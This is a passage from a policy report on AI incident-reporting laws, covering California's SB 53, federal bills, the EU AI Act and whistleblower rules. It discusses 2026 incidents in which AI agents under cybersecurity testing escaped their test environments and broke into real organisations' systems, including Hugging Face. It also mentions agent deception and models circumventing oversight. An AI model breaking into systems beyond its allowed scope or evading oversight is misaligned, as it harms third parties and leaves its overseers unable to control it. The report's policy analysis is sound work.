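Its definition of a safety incident did not require anyone to be hurt. The definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. It also included a critical failure of technical controls, and OpenAI's closed test environment had failed.

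However, the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human oversight. It also included other grave harms of similar severity. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The state probably has the stronger argument, since agents with stolen credentials on the open internet are more dangerous than agents inside a closed test. The model would also have had to cost more than $100 million in computing. OpenAI's most capable models likely did, but their computing costs are not public.

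SB 1047 would have done less to speed up reporting. Its 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, would have expired on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly. The bill might have mattered more in May, if the irregular activity OpenAI detected then had met the same definition. In that case, the Attorney General could have asked questions two months before the attack.

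Calvin also argues that SB 1047's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. Developers would have needed a yearly independent audit from January 2026, though the first might not have been finished by July. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have stopped OpenAI's test, because it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". But developers would have had to take reasonable care with their models before training began, and keep the ability to shut them down.

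Wiener has a political interest in this comparison because he is running for Congress and has made AI safety part of his campaign. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign.

### The other break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that the company had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, and the organisations' names were very similar to those of the invented targets in the tests. Anthropic halted the testing, told the organisations, brought in an outside group to review the incidents and published an account on 30 July.

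The earliest of these tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months. SB 53's 15-day deadline would not have required Anthropic to report it sooner, because the deadline starts at discovery.

Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports on such models, so it would not have required a report of that incident even if somebody had been injured. She asked whether legislators should lower the compute threshold now that less capable models could also do dangerous things.

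Meta disclosed a similar break-in within days of OpenAI's disclosure. KQED had warned in July that silence from other developers, including Meta and Google DeepMind, did not mean they had no incidents. Google later confirmed breaches involving its Gemini models, but only after a press report.

OpenAI did not disclose everything itself either. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had previously made public. OpenAI learned in August of access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government at least ten days later, on 10 September.

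| Event | Discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure | Did a law require the developer to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face before 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Law enforcement and EU authorities; dates unclear | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Not SB 53, according to Cal OES; possibly the AI Act |
| Claude models at three organisations | Anthropic, in late July | In contact with Cal OES by 10 August | Anthropic on 30 July | Not SB 53, according to Cal OES |
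| Break-in by a Meta system | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, by 10 August | Not SB 53, according to Cal OES |
| OpenAI agents and a German website | Unclear | Unclear | Reuters, in September | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| Gemini breaches | Unclear | Unclear | Press report, then confirmed by Google | No clear duty |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in August | Australian government on 10 September | Unclear | No clear duty |

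The table is weak evidence of which firms are safest. Anthropic is listed with three incidents partly because it searched its records and published what it found, while a developer that did neither would not appear.

Disclosure also spread from one firm to another. Anthropic knew what to look for because OpenAI had described its own case, much as an airline can check its procedures after a warning from NASA. But the information came through the press, and nothing required other developers to check for similar cases.

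More general American laws did not fill the gap. CNA's explainer of 16 September describes when they apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a break-in at a much smaller company may not be material to a firm the size of Meta. Every state also requires companies to notify people if a breach exposes certain personal information. That duty usually falls on the company that held the data, so a company breached by an AI agent may have to disclose the breach publicly even when the agent's developer does not.

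Developer reporting also works only if developers can see what their models do. The Livermore witness explained that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without the developer's knowledge. If such a model broke into a company, its developer might have no logs of the break-in and nothing to report.

### What is known about compliance

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Snow's answer did not settle the matter, because he did not say how many incident reports Cal OES had received. The reports are confidential, but nothing in the law clearly stops Cal OES from disclosing the number.

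Few events meet the definition, so a year without reports could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that a firm had hidden something. The yearly summary due from January 2027 will cover only critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed, so it need not include any of the break-ins in the table.

The summaries on internal use would be a better test of compliance, because large frontier developers must send them even if nobody has been hurt. Developers that followed the standard three-month schedule should have sent two by August. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES "can receive" these summaries and that they would help it identify patterns of risk, but he did not say whether any had arrived. A legislator could ask which large developers have sent summaries without asking what the summaries contained.

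Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal that accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers. A campaign group could file its own report on the Hugging Face break-in and argue that the agents' deception qualified, although Cal OES would not have to review it.

Snow added that his staff had briefed frontier developers on their duties after the summer's incidents and were writing procedures for responding to extreme AI events. This was more than seven months after the law took effect, which suggests that the agency had set up a way to receive reports before it had fully worked out how to handle them.

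OpenAI may also have duties under SB 53 whether or not the break-in was reportable. Its published framework must cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If OpenAI ignored that framework when it saw warning signs in May, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ignored the framework, but the outside investigators had agreed not to look at the safeguards.

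### The notice to the European Union

OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI. The AI Act is therefore more likely than SB 53 to have brought the incident to officials' attention, although the public learned nothing from the notice and its date is unclear.

The law may have required OpenAI to report the incident. The Act's exemption for testing may not have applied, because one of the two models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If that model was on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have found it harder to claim that the whole incident was pre-release research. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 25 July. Or OpenAI may have decided that reporting was safer than arguing over whether it had to.

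The Commission's power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, after OpenAI had identified its agents. The Commission can now request documents and fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers. It could therefore ask about the May events that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out. But the Act protects confidential information in the answers, so the public may learn little from them.

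### Investigations by state attorneys general

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico article, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

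Bonta also has leverage from an agreement he signed with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring as a for-profit company. The agreement contained binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. An investigation under that agreement or general state law could reveal more than an incident report would, because SB 53 requires little more than a short statement.

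Other states acted without a reporting law for frontier developers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. These officials could act because they had read about the break-in. Such investigative powers are much less useful when nobody outside the firm knows there is something to investigate.

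### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked the state to require stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

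This would help with a weakness of SB 53, because a firm that monitors its tests is less likely to discover a break-in only months later. The word "could" would also cover some near misses. But the quoted request is for monitoring and security, and does not explicitly include a change to which incidents California requires firms to report. Without that change, a developer might detect another incident like the one involving Hugging Face and still have no duty to tell Cal OES. The definition also seems to exclude cases where a model escapes its test but never threatens another organisation's confidential information.

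Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. He also found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the Legislature was considering the bill. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs an institute on verification, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

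Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Kimura's argument that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that small firms often could not afford to comply.

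The new duties would probably hold back competitors less than he suggests if they apply only to firms that SB 53 already covers. Few start-ups can afford to train a model above the law's compute threshold, and its heavier duties also depend on revenue. Rivals that could be affected, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, had break-ins of their own.

The break-ins did more than any campaign to change OpenAI's position. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. Hugging Face was difficult to dismiss as alarmist because it had been the victim of a break-in. Campaigners made a smaller contribution by having a specific law ready for OpenAI to endorse.

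OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature appears not to have amended SB 53 before the session ended on 31 August. In September, Newsom's spokesperson defended the law to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

For the law's yearly review, the California Legislature told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to only three definitions, all concerning which models and firms the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could bring more developers under the law without making another incident like the Hugging Face one reportable.

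Cal OES can also let developers comply by following federal rules or guidance at least as strict as SB 53. In theory, it could designate the October 2026 federal guidance if it judged that guidance strict enough. A developer that chose this route would then violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. But the route would be optional, and a developer that wants to report less would have no reason to choose it.

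## Why does the United States still have no federal reporting law?

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed making AI developers report incidents to the federal government, but by early December 2026 none of their bills had become law. Some large developers also support a federal reporting duty. The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has also mostly preferred voluntary promises.

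### What existing federal law leaves out

Federal reporting rules mostly apply to the victim of a computer attack or the maker of a regulated product. Listed companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. Banks must notify their regulators of a serious computer failure or attack within 36 hours, and makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours.

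None of these rules is aimed at a developer whose model attacks somebody else. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank might have to tell its regulator, but the developer would have no matching duty. Hacking is a federal crime, but a firm that discovers its software has hacked someone generally doesn't have to report itself. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, says the country therefore has "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

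### The proposals compared

Congress has had proposals since 2024, when Croxton and colleagues asked it to set up a voluntary reporting hub. In 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

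The table compares the main proposals of 2026 on reporting alone.

| Proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief, less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Commerce Department, which passes the gravest cases to Congress within 48 hours | State reporting laws remain, but states may not use the federal reports against the developer |
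| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte), July text | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief, and 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Commerce Department, and any state attorney general who opts in | Bars state rules on incident reports, transparency and audits, with no expiry date |
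| Anthropic's draft bill | Critical safety incidents | Not public | Commerce Department | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Planned release of a powerful model, or of a substantially modified one | Before release | National Security Agency (NSA) | None reported |

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill with the broadest reporting duty on 25 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report capabilities as well as events. For example, a developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department that its model could materially speed up attacks on important software, even if nobody had used the model that way. The same rule would apply to a model that could help with biological weapons, or one that showed, unprompted, that it could automate AI research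 in ways that might threaten national security or public safety.

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under Moran's bill, because the agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The bill exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, but only if customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act if they were. OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved. The irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May might also have been reportable.

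The duty to report near misses applies only when serious harm was reasonably likely and luck or someone other than the developer prevented it. It does not apply if the developer's own safeguard stopped the harm.

Moran's bill also makes reporting less risky for developers. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate the developer or penalise it for the incident. A victim could still sue using information from elsewhere, and officials could use the report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself. Public-records laws would not apply to the reports. In the survey Wei and Heim cite, most physicians said similar protection would make them more likely to report.

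The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a firm that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $200 million. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, reporting would cost less on average than hiding the incident once the chance of discovery exceeded about 7%, compared with about 20% under SB 53's maximum fine. Commerce could also inspect records and issue subpoenas, which would make discovery more likely.

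The bill covers only the models and developers that Commerce designates by regulation. If officials never finished the regulation, as happened with the proposed rule under President Biden's executive order, no developer would have to report anything. Behaviour such as trying to get round a safeguard may also be common in advanced models, so the agency could receive a large number of minor reports unless it carefully defined what triggers a report.

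In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, and then divided it into smaller bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It adopts the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws but removes the requirement for death or injury from two of them. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four would then count as incidents even if they caused no harm. Developers would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, which would restore nationwide a duty that New York's Legislature approved and then gave up.

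The bill would also require firms to report a loss of control even if no one was injured, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and at the California hearing OpenAI declined to apply the term to the break-in, so firms could dispute whether an incident counts.

The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers and require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It would also require yearly compliance audits of large developers, and independent assessments of the very largest at least every six months. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the June draft's daily penalties already went far beyond the state laws' caps. Unlike Moran's bill, the act would not keep incident reports out of lawsuits. Officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so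 they could not extend the law to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

Anthropic's draft is private, and most public information about it comes from a Politico report of 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would require covered developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The 72-hour deadline in press accounts applies to outside evaluators who find an imminent risk, not to developers reporting incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

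The bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require capability disclosures instead of incident reports. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The review would happen shortly before release, which could be too late to prevent the model from escaping during earlier testing.

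### The dispute over preemption

Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same matter. The Trump administration failed to get preemption into two pieces of legislation in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened states' broadband funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

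An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the communications commission's efforts. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, objected that the administration wanted to stop states from acting while doing nothing itself. But he did not oppose a federal law as such. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he said his law would make a good national standard.

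Supporters of preemption argue that developers serve the whole country and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against "regulating ourselves" into falling behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

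This argument is weak for incident reporting today because the three state laws are so alike. It would be stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions. A better argument for a federal law is that one agency could compare incidents from every developer and check them against classified information. The FRONTIER Act would also let any state's attorney general receive the reports and sue over violations, whereas only three states have such laws now.

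Opponents fear that a federal law would stop states from fixing its gaps, and the text of the FRONTIER Act supports this fear. The act would bar states from requiring developers to report many kinds of incidents, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophe. The act itself would require reports of only four kinds of incident. States therefore could not require reports of failed safeguards or near misses, even though federal law would not require them either.

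Federal preemption would still let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the consumer-protection laws some attorneys general are using to investigate OpenAI. It is somewhat unclear whether preemption would cover existing state frontier laws, because the clause refers to "new substantive obligations" without saying what they must be newer than. However, Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

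In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. The draft's clause overriding state laws on developing AI models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of subjects, but its preemption has no time limit, so a mistake in its definition of an incident could last until Congress agreed to correct it.

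Anthropic's position on blocking state AI laws depends on what a federal law would contain. In June the company asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its October draft would override state laws on incident reporting. The two positions are consistent if the draft is rigorous enough, but outsiders cannot properly judge that while its definition of an incident and its reporting deadline remain private.

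### The letter of 16 September

After the summer's break-ins, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer and the other senators. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, they asked for binding federal standards that would set a minimum and for states to keep the right to go further.

The signatories included

- AI safety groups, such as Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm,
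- consumer and government-reform groups, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Common Cause and Issue One,
- groups concerned with children and families, such as Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and
- Economic Security Project Action, the national counterpart of one of SB 53's sponsors.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was one of five individual signatories. No labour union signed, although the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had opposed the June draft's preemption for similar reasons.

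The groups complained that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They argued that voluntary promises went only as far as the companies allowed, and asked for compulsory, independent and transparent evaluations of advanced models. They also wanted the government to set the safety standards itself.

The letter does not explicitly ask for a duty to report incidents, or propose a definition of an incident, a deadline for reports or a body to receive them. The groups may have assumed that any serious federal bill would include a reporting duty, since the FRONTIER Act already did. Still, after a summer of late and partial disclosures, they made standards and evaluations their minimum demands. Senators could meet those demands without requiring prompt incident reports.

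### Electricity as a clue to computation

Other bills in Congress would make large data centres report their environmental impact. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183 on 8 June, and Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced its counterpart, S. 4727, the next day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill would require operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report their "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The reports would be public, except for confidential commercial information. A 2024 version proposed only voluntary reports.

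Under the bill, an operator would face a penalty only if its report was more than six months late. The bill doesn't set the amount of the penalty, give the EPA extra money, or override state laws.

Electricity use would give outsiders a rough idea of computing capacity. Suppose each chip in the earlier example needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The ten thousand chips that could complete 10^26 operations in just under four months would then draw 20 megawatts. A site big enough to train a frontier model could therefore fall below the reporting threshold. A 50-megawatt site could run 25,000 such chips and finish the same training in under seven weeks.

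At full power all year, the larger site would use 438 gigawatt-hours, enough for almost eight of these training runs. But the same total could come from one much bigger run, or from answering customers' questions with no training. The operator may rent its chips to several developers, and a developer may spread one run over several sites. Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity. The reports would therefore help officials estimate the most computation a site could have done, but would not show what it was for or which developer did it. Biden's revoked order required direct reporting of large training runs and clusters.

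These bills have a political advantage over bills on AI incidents because people near a data centre can see it and worry about their own electricity bills and water, much as a factory's neighbours could use the Toxics Release Inventory. In November, voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As another incentive to disclose, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make data centres publish their emissions and their energy and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards.

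### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were important to their choice. Wiener won a House seat, so he will be able to vote on any federal law that would replace SB 53, which he wrote.

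Democrats still cannot pass a reporting law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, four more than Democrats will have. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Before the election, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In October, the White House demanded that developers report incidents immediately, which may make a veto harder to justify, but Trump has not promised to sign a reporting law.

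The bills also have little time left. Any that Congress has not passed when new members take their seats on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no other sponsor in July. The bill would leave state reporting laws in place, so its lack of support suggests that preemption is not the only obstacle. But developers also have little reason to lobby for the bill, since they would still have to comply with those state laws. In November Moran became a co-chair of a new AI caucus of more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to investigate AI failures through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community, though these contacts cannot compel a firm to answer.

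The FRONTIER Act is before the same committee and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is instead rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would expand incident reporting. Its preemption terms are close to what the September letter asked for. The election is at least as likely as the letter to explain the rewrite, because Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. She may still need them in the Senate, and losing Obernolte would make them harder to get.

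The Gottheimer–Lawler bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees after it was introduced on 10 November. H.R. 9183 is with two House committees, including Energy and Commerce, where Barragán sits. Anthropic's draft has no publicly announced sponsor. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own Senate bill on catastrophic risks. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework that would require prompt reports of loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards.

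When Democrats become the majority in January, they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas, and they will need neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature to use that power. Their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand OpenAI's records from May, for example. But it has to know what to ask for, and it can investigate only a few cases at a time.

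The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. If some of those states pass broader reporting laws, developers will have more reason to want a single federal rule, and campaigners will be able to ask for more in return.

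## What would make withholding harder than reporting?

Any legislature that wants a stronger reporting law in 2027 can choose from several sets of proposals. GovAI published one on 18 September 2026, in a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It recommends that governments

- make developers report near misses,
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use,
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses,
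- require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it,
- specify what data developers must preserve,
- try out safe harbours, which protect a firm from some penalties if it reports early and candidly, and
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, focus on making SB 53 work. They call the law a critical first step, but think California still needs to evaluate models better and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

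California officials published a third set of proposals on 16 November, with advice from four outside experts. They are not binding until the Legislature acts (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

In the earlier formula, a firm weighs what it would lose by reporting against the chance that withholding is discovered and what it would lose then. Most of these remedies raise the chance of discovery, while safe harbours reduce what the firm loses by reporting.

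### Wider triggers

Most of the summer's break-ins fell outside SB 53 because they hurt nobody. Higher fines would not have changed that, since a firm breaks no rule by staying silent about an event the law doesn't cover. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. In September, Governor Newsom told his experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like that one to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

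The main objection to a wider definition is that it would flood the agency with reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasises getting "actionable information" to the right people in time. Leading developers founded the Forum, so it has an interest in a narrow reporting duty, but the concern is reasonable.

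A careful definition can keep out many trivial reports. Wei and Heim separate the stages that lead to harm. For example, in a test of an AI agent's hacking skills, a flaw in the network restrictions is a hazard. Running the agent there creates a situation in which the flaw matters. It is a near miss if the agent starts to exploit the flaw and an engineer happens to cut the connection in time, and a harm event if the agent enters another company's systems. A law could require reports only from the near miss onward, so that developers would not have to report every software flaw they find.

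The number of serious cases may also be manageable. Anthropic found only three break-ins when it searched some 141,000 test records. A search for near misses would presumably have found more, but a developer could report the most serious individually and give totals for the rest in the quarterly summaries SB 53 already requires. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

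A harder objection is that other industries mostly collect near misses voluntarily. Under a duty to report, staff might learn not to look for near misses, or to describe them as something else. But voluntary aviation reports come from many thousands of people, whereas a few firms hold nearly all the records of frontier models. If two of those firms declined to take part, the agency would lack much of the information. GovAI's combination of a duty and a safe harbour seems better suited to such a small industry.

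California's November proposals would widen the definition of a reportable incident and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". The wider definition would matter more than the deadline, because a shorter deadline doesn't help when a firm takes months to notice an incident. The proposals would also make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Outsiders would struggle to check that figure, because the same chips can run ordinary work.

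### Protected insiders

Employees often know about an incident long before an agency does. Suppose a hundred people at a developer know of a hidden incident, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is about 63%. If only ten have legal protection and the others stay silent, the chance falls to just under 10%. In the earlier illustrative calculation, reporting was the firm's better option once the chance of discovery exceeded about 20%, so the number of people the law protects could determine whether the firm reports.

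The assumption that employees act independently is optimistic, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. More than a hundred Cruise employees knew that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's regulator heard about it from another agency.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that this also excludes consultants and external auditors.

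The amendments also narrowed what these employees can safely report. They are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group that had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an insider would need a "crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough.

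SB 53 lets a covered employee warn of a catastrophe that has not happened, so the newspaper's comparison table overstates the law's limits when it says there is no protection before harm occurs. But an engineer who saw the irregular activity at OpenAI in May 2026 would have had to argue that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, or that the company was ignoring its published safety framework. Any employee or contractor can report a safety hazard under the aviation, car and rail laws that the newspaper examined.

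Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* makes the broader criticism that developers need not report a specific new danger in a model already in use until it causes harm, so the burden of raising the alarm falls on a vaguely defined group of employees. SB 53's internal channel only partly relieves them, because it helps much less when managers have decided to hide a problem than when they don't know about it. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a person who uses the channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, and that covered staff must acknowledge a notice of their rights every year.

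Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the newspaper that if more people were protected, more might use the protection unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. His argument is weaker because SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the press. It protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the firm, none of whom is likely to pass a trade secret to a competitor. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and companies have operated under it for decades.

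Nobody has publicly said who asked for the amendments. Scott Wiener said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the organisations involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The November proposals would restore protection to contractors and extend it to former employees.

Legal protection has limits even when it covers the right people. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity if they did not sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 protects pay and benefits but does not mention loss of equity. An engineer whose shares are worth millions may care more about losing them than about losing a salary.

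### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's office called these the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

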